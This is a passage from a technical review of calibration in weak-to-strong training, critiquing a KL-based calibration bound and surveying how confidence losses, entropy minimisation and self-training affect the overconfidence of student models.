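The proof's first step is mistaken because it compares a stated probability with the true probability of each separate item. Calibration only requires the stated probability to match the frequency across all items that received it, which is a much weaker condition.

The theorem fails on a small example in which the questions have fixed answers, half "yes" and half "no". The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every question, so it is perfectly calibrated and has an MCE of 0. The student gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 when that is the answer and 0.49 when it isn't. The two models hardly differ (*d* is about 0.0002), so the theorem would limit the student's MCE to about 0.03. The student's MCE is actually 0.98, because it is always right but only 51% confident. Binning doesn't remove this error, since all the answers fall into one bin with a confidence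 of 0.51 and an accuracy of 1.

The numbers are extreme, but the situation is typical of weak-to-strong training. The student is more accurate than its supervisor but has learned to copy the supervisor's uncertainty. It can be badly underconfident even when its probabilities are very close to those of a well-calibrated supervisor, because a tiny shift toward the right answer on each item is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

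The later steps of the proof are sound, and they show that a model's average distance from the true probabilities can't change by more than the stated amount. Calibration error is never larger than this distance, so the result limits the student's miscalibration, but only weakly. On questions with fixed answers, half the distance is the average probability that the model puts on the wrong class. For a supervisor that always states 0.75 and is right 75% of the time, that probability is 0.375, although its ECE is zero. A student that copied this supervisor exactly would also have an ECE of zero, but the corrected theorem shows only that the student's ECE is at most 0.375.

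The quantity is also a poor measure of calibration. It is the plain absolute error, so it would fall from 0.375 to 0.25 if the same supervisor's confidence were 100% on every answer.

Based on the theorem, Yao and colleagues advise choosing a well-calibrated supervisor and avoiding a student that overfits a badly calibrated one. Both suggestions are reasonable. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has the supervisor's calibration, good or bad. But a student that copies its supervisor *nearly* perfectly does not necessarily have similar calibration.

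### How much room the bound leaves

Even if the theorem held as stated, a student's calibration could still differ a lot from its supervisor's. The gap in binary ECE could be about 0.10 at *d* = 0.01 and about 0.31 at *d* = 0.1. For comparison, the badly calibrated image classifier that Guo and colleagues repaired started with an ECE of 0.165.

These divergences are not large. If the weak label is 0.5, a student that predicts 0.57 has a divergence of 0.01, and one that predicts 0.71 has a divergence of 0.1. The bound is loose partly because of the inequality used. Pinsker's inequality, a standard alternative that is tighter at small divergences, would give bounds of 0.07 and 0.22. Anyone with both sets of predictions can do better still by averaging |*f* − *w*| directly.

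### What happened in the experiments

Yao and colleagues used CAI-Harmless, a dataset of prompts that each come with two responses, one of which is marked as less harmful. They split it at random into three sets of 4,000. They fine-tuned every model on the true labels of the first set, which produced both the supervisors and the ceilings. The supervisors labelled the second set for the students, and the third was the test set.

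The models were four sizes of GPT-2 (Base, Medium, Large and XL) and four of Pythia (70 million to 1 billion parameters), both old families of language models. Each model scores both responses, and a sigmoid converts the difference between the scores into *f*, the model's probability that the first response is better. Swapping the responses turns *f* into 1 − *f*, so a model can't be overconfident about "yes" and underconfident about "no", and the two versions of calibration coincide. Training minimised the KL divergence from the supervisor's soft labels for one epoch, in batches of 32.

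As the supervisor grew larger, students became more accurate, but their ECE first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues explain this U-shape as a trade-off, in which a larger supervisor is closer to the student but has worse calibration to pass on. Larger students also tended to have a higher ECE. The plotted ECE values range from roughly 0.04 to 0.12.

That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Each family had only three supervisors, so a U-shape means only that the middle point is lower than its two neighbours. The bound doesn't predict the shape either, because it only gives a range for the student's ECE, and a curve of almost any shape would fit inside that range. The largest ECE gap between a student and Pythia-70M, the smallest supervisor in its family, can't have been much more than 0.07, and the bound allows a gap that large once *d* exceeds 0.005. Yao and colleagues don't report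 *d*, but these experiments could hardly have contradicted the theorem.

The models' accuracies limit how much of their ECE can come from overconfidence. A bin's confidence can't be above 1, so the overconfident part of ECE can't exceed the error rate. The Pythia models were right about 92% of the time or more, which means at most 0.08 of their ECE could be overconfidence. Yao and colleagues show values near 0.12 in that family, so at least a third of that error must be underconfidence. This is an inference from the plots, but it means that the higher ECE of larger models is not simply a repeat of the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in large image classifiers.

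### Longer training made students more like their supervisors

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues compared one epoch of training with three. Pythia-70M supervised the three larger Pythia models, and GPT-2-Base supervised the three larger GPT-2 models. These were the weakest supervisors but also well calibrated:

| Supervisor | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 0.049 |
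| GPT-2-Base | 90.95% | 0.042 |

After three epochs, the students' accuracy and ECE had both dropped towards these values. GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than GPT-2-Base. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the largest model having the most capacity to overfit to its supervisor's mistakes.

With longer training, the students' probabilities became more trustworthy on average, but their answers got worse. Choosing a run by ECE alone would therefore favor the longer one, even though its PGR is lower.

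ECE may also have dropped because the students were undertrained after one epoch, which is only 125 updates (4,000 examples in batches of 32). If they had not yet learned to be as confident as the labels, further training would have raised their confidence and reduced any underconfidence, whether or not they were also learning the supervisor's errors. The underconfidence in the Pythia family is consistent with this explanation. Training for three epochs on *true* labels would help to separate the two explanations, because a student that was merely undertrained should become better calibrated there too, without losing accuracy.

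### What this implies for a confidence loss

A confidence loss increases *d*, whether or not the student agrees with its supervisor. The resting points from the previous section show by how much, for a weak label of 0.6:

| Confidence weight α | Student's probability | *d* | Bound √(1 − e^(−*d*)) | Actual gap between *f* and *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, student agrees | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
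| 0.5, student disagrees | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.75, student agrees | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.75, student disagrees | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and claims certainty has an ECE of 0.5. At the weight Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the bound would not rule out an ECE that high. Any guarantee that rests on closeness to the supervisor gets weaker as the confidence loss moves the student further from the supervisor. This result is derived from idealised resting points, since nobody in these experiments trained a student with the loss and measured *d*.

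A weaker guarantee is not evidence of worse calibration, however, because the bound applies equally whether calibration improves or worsens. In the previous section's illustration, the same move away from the supervisor, with the same value of *d*, corrected the better student's underconfidence and made the other student overconfident.

A student's improvement over its supervisor depends on disagreement between them, so it would not make sense to keep *d* small for the sake of calibration. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, proves for regression with squared loss, under a convexity assumption, that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's error on the weak labels. Yao and colleagues have a related bound for classification, under which the student's expected log loss differs from the supervisor's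 by at most a constant times √*d*. They call it a paradox that training minimises the disagreement a student needs in order to improve.

The constant in that result depends on the smallest probability that the models give to any class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The constant is about 3 if no prediction is more confident than 0.6, and about 33 if predictions reach 0.9. A confidence loss therefore loosens this second bound through both *d* and the constant.

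### How well calibrated are the weak labels?

If a student inherits any calibration from its supervisor, the supervisor's own calibration matters. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, and the two supervisors in the table above, with ECEs below 0.05, are consistent with that. Burns and colleagues had the supervisor label only examples it hadn't trained on, which helps because it would be far too overconfident on its training examples.

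The labels also have to stay soft. Suppose a calibrated supervisor gives 0.6 to a group of "yes" answers. Rounding these to hard labels turns each one into a 1, and a student that fits them will be certain of answers that are right 60% of the time. People who label data usually give a verdict without a probability, so their labels are hard from the start.

Good calibration on average can also hide errors that the student copies. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 on equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the answer is "yes" for 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The labels are calibrated over the full set, and so is a student that copies them. But the student is overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions, which are likely to be the ones where people most want a capable model's help.

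It's also unclear whether today's students copy their supervisors as much as future ones will. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models may lack the features needed to imitate a small model's predictions, while much more capable models will probably represent human behaviour very well. Their concern is about copied errors, but it should apply to confidence too. A student that can easily predict where people are overconfident could learn to be overconfident in the same places.

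### Teacher calibration in distillation

In knowledge distillation, the more familiar version of this set-up, a large teacher trains a small student. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained two small image classifiers with 17 different teachers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. Students were more accurate when their teachers had lower calibration error. Teacher calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variance in the two students' accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for teacher accuracy.

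Kim and colleagues then softened the teachers' outputs with temperature scaling. This raised student accuracy slightly for all six pairs of related architectures, by 0.13 to 0.99 percentage points with ordinary distillation and by 0.21 to 0.45 points with a stronger method.

These tests measure the student's *accuracy*, so they don't show that students inherit calibration. They also can't fully separate calibration from softness. Kim and colleagues attribute the miscalibration mainly to overconfidence. If so, a better-calibrated teacher also gives softer labels, which are known to act as a regulariser. A test with underconfident teachers, where sharpening the labels would improve calibration, would help show which property matters.

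Their explanation is interesting for another reason. Kim and colleagues model an overconfident teacher as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and a label that puts everything on one class:

$$p \approx (1-k)\,p_{\text{cal}} + k\,y$$

where *k* is the degree of overconfidence and *y* is the true label. This has the same form as the edited label in the auxiliary confidence loss, (1 − α)*w* + α*h*. A student trained with that loss on calibrated weak labels therefore sees much the same targets as one that learns from an overconfident teacher. The difference is where the certainty comes from. In distillation it comes from the true label, which is already in the student's loss, so the extra weight adds no information and drowns out the teacher's finer distinctions. In weak-to-strong training it comes from the student's own guess, which may contain knowledge that the weak label lacks. This could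 explain why sharper targets hurt accuracy in one setting and improve it in the other. But the student's guess, unlike the true label, can be wrong, and the target is just as sharp when it is.

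## What have weak-to-strong experiments measured in students trained with a confidence loss?

Since 2023, several groups have trained students with a confidence loss and measured the students' accuracy, how well they rank items, and how often they agree with their supervisors. Five studies give results in some detail, but none appears to include an ECE, a Brier score, a log loss against true labels or a reliability diagram for a student trained with the auxiliary confidence loss. With a few assumptions, their accuracy figures still put a limit on how overconfident such a student could be.

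### Accuracy and agreement on the original tasks

Burns and colleagues compared the auxiliary confidence loss with plain weak-label training on their 22 language datasets. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the widest gap they tested, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student almost reached the ceiling. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. It also didn't help on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with true labels.

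They also measured agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. The loss lowered it considerably, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. In a yes-or-no task this has an exact meaning, because a student that doesn't copy a mistake must be right. If the supervisor's accuracy is *s* and the student copies a share *m* of its mistakes, then

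$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-s)(1-2m)$$

So agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the mistakes.

The choice of stopping point also mattered less with the confidence loss. When the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong student was wide, choosing that point with true labels instead of weak ones raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points under plain training, but only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

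All these measures count answers and ignore the probabilities attached to them. The nearest exception is a remark by Burns and colleagues that larger students match their supervisors less closely, even when measured by cross-entropy, which does depend on the student's probabilities. But they give no values, and the comparison seems to be with the weak labels, so a student could score badly because it is right where its supervisor is wrong, or just because it is overconfident.

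A side experiment in the same paper mimicked future models that can easily predict what their human supervisors would say. It added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer, so that the student could copy it with no effort. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

A student that copies all of its supervisor's answers may be the worst case for calibration, because the loss makes it more confident than the supervisor but no more accurate.

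### A replication scored by ranking

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It started with 25 datasets and dropped four on which every model was nearly perfect. It used the confidence loss with α = 0.5 by default, and PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets.

Its PGR uses ROC AUC in place of accuracy. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher *f* than a randomly chosen "no" item, so it compares the two classes, whereas the AUROC defined earlier compares right answers with wrong ones. Both depend only on order, so neither measures overconfidence. Adding the same number to every logit would leave ROC AUC unchanged, even though the shift could flip many answers. ROC AUC is therefore even less informative about probabilities than accuracy, which at least drops when too many items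 fall on the wrong side of 0.5.

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI ran two one-sided paired tests, a *t*-test (*p* = 0.135) and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (*p* = 0.079), and called the evidence weak. The count alone looks stronger, since 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But both tests also account for the size of each difference, so the confidence loss probably won by small margins most of the time and sometimes lost by larger ones.

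One would expect a small effect at this scale. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the original plots, assuming that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit in that region, so the replication neither confirms nor undermines the large gain they found for the widest gap between supervisor and student. EleutherAI also tried the entropy penalty and the confidence-window loss, and found neither convincingly better than cross-entropy.

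For early stopping, EleutherAI kept the checkpoint with the best AUC against held-out weak predictions, and Burns and colleagues kept the one with the best accuracy against held-out weak labels. Neither measure changes if the student becomes more confident without changing its answers or how it ranks them. In ordinary training, stopping on log loss often limits overconfidence, but stopping on AUC or accuracy doesn't provide that protection.

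### Small weights, and weights picked by accuracy

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, used a much lower confidence weight, α = 0.2. They wanted the weak labels to dominate because they worried that the confidence term would be erratic in batches of only 16 items. They trained GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless, which their group's calibration study also used, and the confidence term slightly improved accuracy averaged over three runs.

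This is a mild test of the loss. At α = 0.2, a freely adjustable prediction can keep disagreeing with a weak label only if the label's confidence is no higher than 0.625. The smallest GPT-2 supervisor is right about 91% of the time on this dataset. If its confidence is similar, the loss term would raise the confidence of a student that mostly agrees with it by only about 2 points. Even a direct measurement of ECE might have missed an increase that small.

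The threshold may also be a problem. Yao and colleagues write each pair with the preferred response first, so "first" is always the correct answer. If their code kept that order and set the threshold at the batch median, as Burns and colleagues did, the threshold would convert half the predictions in every batch to the wrong hard label. For those pairs, a weak label of 0.9 would become a target of 0.72, and the confidence term would make the student less confident. Randomly swapping the responses or using a fixed threshold of 0.5 would avoid this, but their description of the loss doesn't make clear whether they did either.

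Applying reverse cross-entropy to the weak labels while keeping the confidence term gave higher accuracy. When the student agrees with its supervisor, both terms of this loss push the prediction towards 1, with no intermediate value where they balance. The more accurate loss should therefore also distort confidence more, but a comparison on accuracy alone was bound to favour it.

Xu and colleagues tested the confidence loss on 17 combinations of models and datasets. They tried six versions of it, from two weights and three warm-up lengths, and reported the best result for each combination. Here is how it compares with plain cross-entropy:

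| Dataset | Combinations | Confidence loss ahead | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless (less harmful response) | 6 | 1 | −0.38 to +0.63 |
| HH-RLHF (preferred response) | 6 | 6 | +0.04 to +1.70 |
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 3 | 3 | +0.30 to +0.60 |
| ImageNet (images) | 2 | 1 | −0.01 to +1.38 |

That is 11 wins out of 17, with a head start from picking the best of six versions.

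HH-RLHF, where the loss won every time, is the dataset on which I would expect the worst calibration.

 

On a dataset where every accuracy comparison favours the confidence loss, students trained with the loss were right on 66% to 69% of pairs. Xu and colleagues tried α = 0.5 as one of the loss's weights. At that weight, if the weak labels give a simplified student's answers an average probability of 0.5 or more, the student's mean confidence is at least 75%. With the measured accuracy, it would be overconfident by at least about 6 points.

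### A method meant to calibrate uncertainty

Of these studies, *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems the most likely to have measured calibration. It replaces the single supervisor with three or five, to stand in for people who disagree, and combines their labels using a Bayesian method called evidential deep learning. The student assigns each class a positive number for the evidence supporting it. The probability of a class is its share of the total, so evidence of 6 for "yes" and 4 for "no" gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Evidence of 60 and 40 gives the same probability but represents much firmer knowledge.

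The main part of Cui and colleagues' loss is −log(*a*ₖ / *a*₀), where *a*ₖ is the evidence for the labelled class and *a*₀ is the total. This is ordinary cross-entropy on the student's probability, so it is the same whether the evidence for two classes is 6 and 4 or 60 and 40. A second term, which they added to penalise incorrect predictions and calibrate the uncertainty estimates, has to control the amount of evidence. It does this by shrinking the evidence for every class except the target.

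That makes sense when the target is the true answer. But Cui and colleagues also adapted the auxiliary confidence loss to their method, and there the target is the student's own answer. The term, which was meant to keep uncertainty estimates accurate, then pushes the student further towards certainty by shrinking the evidence against that answer. If the 4 for "no" falls to its minimum of 1 and the 6 for "yes" doesn't change, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.60 to 0.86.

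The accuracy gains depend on combining the Bayesian method with the confidence loss. On SciQ, a set of science questions, with five supervisors and Qwen-7B as the student, the Bayesian method without the confidence loss had a PGR of 0.627, slightly below the 0.641 from averaging the losses over the five supervisors' labels. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian method reached 0.828 and averaging reached 0.754. Cui and colleagues report accuracy and PGR for these students but no calibration score, so the results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates were well calibrated.

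They also tested text generation by having a Llama-2-7B student extract details such as times and place names from requests to a home assistant. Adding the confidence loss lowered the score with four of the five single supervisors, though most of the drops were no larger than the variation between runs.

### What the accuracies imply about confidence

Cui and colleagues print exact accuracies for supervisors and students, which makes a rough check possible. Assume that the supervisor's mean confidence equals its accuracy *s*. A weak label never gives the student's answer a higher probability than it gives the supervisor's own answer, so the average weak-label support for the student's answers is at most *s*. For a student with accuracy *A*, the formula for confidence then gives

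$$\text{mean confidence} - A \;\le\; \alpha + (1-\alpha)s - A$$

With α = 0, the right-hand side is *s* − *A*. A plain student that fits calibrated weak labels and still beats its supervisor must therefore be underconfident, by at least as much as it has improved. With a confidence loss, the limit depends on whether the gain in accuracy keeps up with the added confidence. The last column below takes α = 0.5 as an example:

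| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Plain student | With confidence loss | Limit on overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT2-Large | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 3 |
| SciQ | OPT-1.3B | 69.9% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 1 |
| SciQ | Pythia-1.4B | 68.5% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 5 |
| CosmosQA | GPT2-Large | 64.2% | 65.2% | 65.1% | 17 |
| CosmosQA | OPT-1.3B | 64.2% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 12 |
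| CosmosQA | Pythia-1.4B | 65.4% | 68.5% | 73.1% | 10 |

On SciQ, the loss could hardly make the student overconfident on average, and it would probably correct much underconfidence. The plain student supervised by OPT-1.3B, for instance, would be underconfident by at least 11 points. The results look much worse on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading comprehension. With GPT2-Large as supervisor, the loss added nothing to accuracy but could have left the student up to 17 points overconfident. That 17-point limit applies exactly when the student always agrees with its supervisor, and a student that has barely improved on its supervisor may well be copying most of the supervisor's answers.

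These calculations assume a simplified student. A real one could fall outside the limits if it stops training before it converges, or if it is more confident on its training items than on new ones. The limits also apply only to the average, so a student could stay within them and still be badly overconfident on hard questions. Still, the calculations suggest looking first at datasets where the confidence loss failed to raise accuracy. A median PGR across 22 datasets gives those cases little weight.

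### The measurements that exist, and why PGR misses the cost

Two sets of published measurements are relevant to student calibration, both from training without a confidence loss. One is the ECE under plain KL training described in the previous section. The other is from Xu and colleagues, who plotted students' log loss against true labels on Amazon Polarity and a dataset of Twitter posts.

With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor on Amazon Polarity, Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student had a lower log loss than their 14-billion-parameter student, but the larger student was more accurate, by 95.9% to 95.5%. The accuracy difference amounts to four reviews in a test set of 1,000, and the accuracy and log-loss results probably come from different runs, so it may be noise. If it is real, the larger student gave slightly better answers with worse probabilities, which accuracy alone would not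 show. Xu and colleagues also trained students with the auxiliary confidence loss on this dataset, but reported only their accuracy, not their log loss.

Other measurements may exist. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, uses the original confidence loss, an adaptive version for vision models and the Bayesian method as baselines. Its students include Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a large image model. Anyone with saved test predictions from such students could compute their ECE and log loss in minutes, because the test sets already have true labels.

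The gap probably persists because overconfidence doesn't change accuracy-based PGR. The student from the earlier illustration is right 90% of the time, with a mean weak-label support of 0.6. If its answers stay fixed, its log loss is 0.325 at α = 0.75, 0.409 at α = 0.95 and 0.556 at α = 0.99. The last figure is slightly worse than the 0.551 it had under plain training. Its PGR is the same at all three weights, so someone tuning α on accuracy would see nothing wrong with 0.99.

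## What do related training methods show about sharpening and overconfidence?

The closest measurements of how a confidence loss affects calibration come from related training methods. Some reward certainty directly, while others train a model on its own answers or on those of a better-informed teacher. Nearly all of them make the model more confident. How overconfident it becomes depends on how well calibrated it was before training and how much its accuracy improves.

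### Entropy minimisation on single images

Test-time prompt tuning is close in form to a confidence loss because it minimises the entropy of the model's own prediction. It adapts CLIP without using labels. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". For each test picture, the method makes 64 altered copies and keeps the 10% on which CLIP's predictions have the lowest entropy. It averages the predictions over those copies and takes one gradient step on the phrase (stored as adjustable numbers) to lower the entropy of the average. CLIP then classifies the picture with the adjusted phrase.

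Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, measured two versions of CLIP before and after this step:

| Test sets | CLIP version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 image datasets | ViT-B/16 | 63.95% → 65.19% | 4.33% → 11.30% |
| 4 variants of ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 57.22% → 60.74% | 4.98% → 11.90% |
| 11 image datasets | ResNet-50 | 56.04% → 58.06% | 5.38% → 11.31% |
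| 4 variants of ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 40.70% → 43.83% | 7.09% → 17.55% |

One gradient step raised accuracy by one to four points but more than doubled ECE each time. To find out why ECE rose, Liang and colleagues kept the answers from after the step but gave each one CLIP's confidence from before it. This removed most of the added ECE, so the increase came mainly from inflated confidence rather than from changed answers.

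The change in ECE varied widely between datasets. On a set of texture photographs, the larger CLIP's ECE rose from 8.24% to 20.96%. On Caltech101, where CLIP was already right 94% of the time, it fell from 5.91% to 4.36%. That drop would make sense if CLIP had been underconfident on Caltech101, because raising its confidence would then have improved its calibration.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a method of this kind harms calibration. A related method that maximises confidence by adjusting a small set of added weights reached 64.48% accuracy on the 11 datasets, less than a point below prompt tuning, but its ECE was 28.60%.

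The effect should have the same direction in weak-to-strong training, and *COME* (2024) reports the same tendency towards extreme confidence in other test-time methods. The size of the effect will probably differ, because the models start from different calibration. CLIP starts out well calibrated, so nearly all the confidence it gains beyond its small gain in accuracy is overconfidence. A student that outperforms a calibrated supervisor under plain weak-label training starts out underconfident, so it can gain some confidence before it becomes overconfident. Training on the weak label also limits how confident the student becomes, whereas prompt tuning limits this only by stopping after one step. The weak-to-strong results most like prompt tuning are those where the confidence loss raised accuracy very little, as on CosmosQA.

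### Five rounds of self-training

Entropy minimisation resembles self-training, as *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) points out, because both use the model's own predictions as the training signal. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured what self-training does to confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for five rounds and ran the main comparisons with three random seeds. In each round, the model wrote one short answer to each of the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on those answers for two passes. Nobody checked the answers, so the model received no outside information about which were correct.

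They tested the model on 600 multiple-choice exam questions and read its confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. The original model was right 57.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 96.3%. Anything that lowered the model's confidence would therefore lower its ECE, even if it made the model badly underconfident. So they first calibrated the original model with temperature scaling, which took a temperature of about 10.5, and applied the same temperature to the model after the last round. "Drift" is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy at that fixed temperature.

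| | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Drift | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, but the model became about 5 points too confident. Among the 120 questions in its most confident fifth, errors also rose from 16 to 24 on average, which would matter to someone who accepted only the model's surest answers. AUROC did not reflect this increase because it gives every pair of one right and one wrong answer the same weight, wherever the pair falls in the ranking.

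Sumit and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly changes the model's temperature, which one number can correct. Their ECE figures only weakly support this for the basic version of the loop. After five rounds, ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 with a temperature refitted on true labels. Refitting made so little difference partly because the test was small. They fitted each temperature on half of the questions and tested it on the other 300. With ten equally full bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 300 questions by chance. The evidence for a temperature shift is much stronger in the variants below, where confidence changed more.

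In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that ECE rises when language models repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers. Most of their tests used prompting alone, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so they are weaker evidence of what a training loss does.

### Why the model became surer

Training a model on its own answers doesn't necessarily raise its confidence. If a model gives an answer a probability of 70% and trains on random samples of its own output, that answer is the target 70% of the time, and the upward and downward changes to its probability cancel on average. This is the sampled version of the soft self-target described earlier, whose gradient is zero. When confidence does rise, something must therefore upset this balance, and Sumit and colleagues identify two causes.

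One is truncated sampling. The model chose each token (a word or piece of a word) only from the most likely options that together made up 95% of the probability. If a single token had at least 95%, the model always picked it. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and at 90% after five rounds, so less of the model's remaining uncertainty reached the training data as it became sharper.

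The other cause is training on the same sampled answers more than once. The first pass over an answer makes it more likely. By the second pass, the answer is no longer a fair sample from the current model, and training on it again pulls the model further towards that one answer.

To separate the two, they tracked the average entropy of the model's outputs on its training questions. In the basic loop, the model kept about 80% of its entropy from one round to the next. Turning off truncation raised this to 86%, and fitting each answer only once raised it to 94%. A control that fitted half of the answers twice, for the same number of updates as a single pass, kept 88%, so the benefit of a single pass was not due only to less training. With both changes, entropy on the trivia answers stayed flat for all the rounds they tracked, though they ran this version with only one seed. The model still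 ended up underconfident on the exam questions, with a drift of −0.073.

The hardened prediction in the auxiliary confidence loss is an extreme form of truncation. If the student is 70% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no item, sampling with the 95% cut-off could still produce either answer, and the pulls toward the two answers would still cancel on average. Hardening always makes the 70% answer the target, so the loss breaks this balance by design, on doubtful items as well as easy ones. Repetition matters less because the loss recomputes the hardened prediction at each step.

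Still, the drift of 0.049 shouldn't be used as an estimate for a student trained with a confidence loss. The self-trained model had no weak labels to limit its confidence, and it became more confident without becoming more accurate. It was also tested on a different task from the one it trained on, while weak-to-strong students usually train and test on the same kind of question.

### What the remedies changed

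Sumit and colleagues tried several remedies, some from research on "model collapse", the loss of variety that can occur when models train on their own output. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens to which the model already assigns more than 90% probability. An entropy bonus rewards uncertain outputs, the reverse of the entropy penalty discussed earlier. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model predicts more confidently. The last two columns compare ECE at the original temperature with ECE after entropy matching, a correction explained below.

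| Version of the loop | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy of surest fifth | ECE, original temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Half the answers, fitted twice | −0.003 | 0.721 | 0.817 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Each answer fitted once | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
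| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two untruncated answers per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

No version did well on both temperature and discrimination. Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and the single pass kept the model close to calibrated but didn't clearly improve AUROC. Focal loss and the two-answer version improved AUROC but made the model underconfident. Replacing half of the model's answers with the datasets' reference answers made it the most underconfident. The AUROC differences are small, and three seeds are too few to tell whether focal loss did anything more than reduce the amount of training.

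The model drifted more when it trained only on the half of its answers that it was surest of, reaching +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. This was a single run, but it suggests that any weak-to-strong method that filters training items by the student's confidence could have the same problem.

Entropy matching corrects the temperature without new labels. After each round, Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the calibrated original. In every version but one, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of what they got by refitting the temperature on true labels. The exception was label smoothing, which trains on softened targets, where ECE was 0.102 with entropy matching and 0.081 with true labels. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, training on reference answers alone had left ECE at 0.247. Entropy matching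 cut it to 0.057, compared with 0.059 from true labels. Focal loss kept its advantage in ranking after entropy matching, so the combination came closest to getting both ranking and calibration right.

The method needs true labels once, to calibrate the original model. It also assumes that the model should be as uncertain after training as before. That was reasonable here because accuracy hardly changed, but weak-to-strong training aims to raise accuracy. On SciQ, a student trained with the confidence loss reached 84% accuracy, while its supervisor, OPT-1.3B, had 70%. If the supervisor was calibrated, matching the student's entropy to the supervisor's would keep the student's confidence near 70%, leaving it underconfident by about 14 points.

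### Certainty rewards rarely change the answer

A confidence term might also help by correcting wrong answers during training, which would justify some of the added confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in reinforcement learning in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained a separate copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of 25 maths problems for 100 epochs, rewarding it for certainty. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial top answer.

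That agrees with the earlier derivation for a single freely adjustable prediction, but the derivation is incomplete because sharpening on some items can improve answers to others. In the same experiments, He and colleagues trained the model on six other problems where the answers that earned the highest reward were mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

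They also trained on a large set of maths problems, this time rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. At first this worked about as well as training on true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and tuning the settings only delayed the decline. Even the most stable settings failed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

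He and colleagues measured accuracy and entropy but not calibration error, so the overconfidence in the later stages is inferred from rising certainty and falling accuracy. A similar collapse is less likely in weak-to-strong training, because the weak labels constrain the student and Burns and colleagues' language runs lasted at most two epochs. Raising α towards 1 or training for much longer would increase the risk.

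### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

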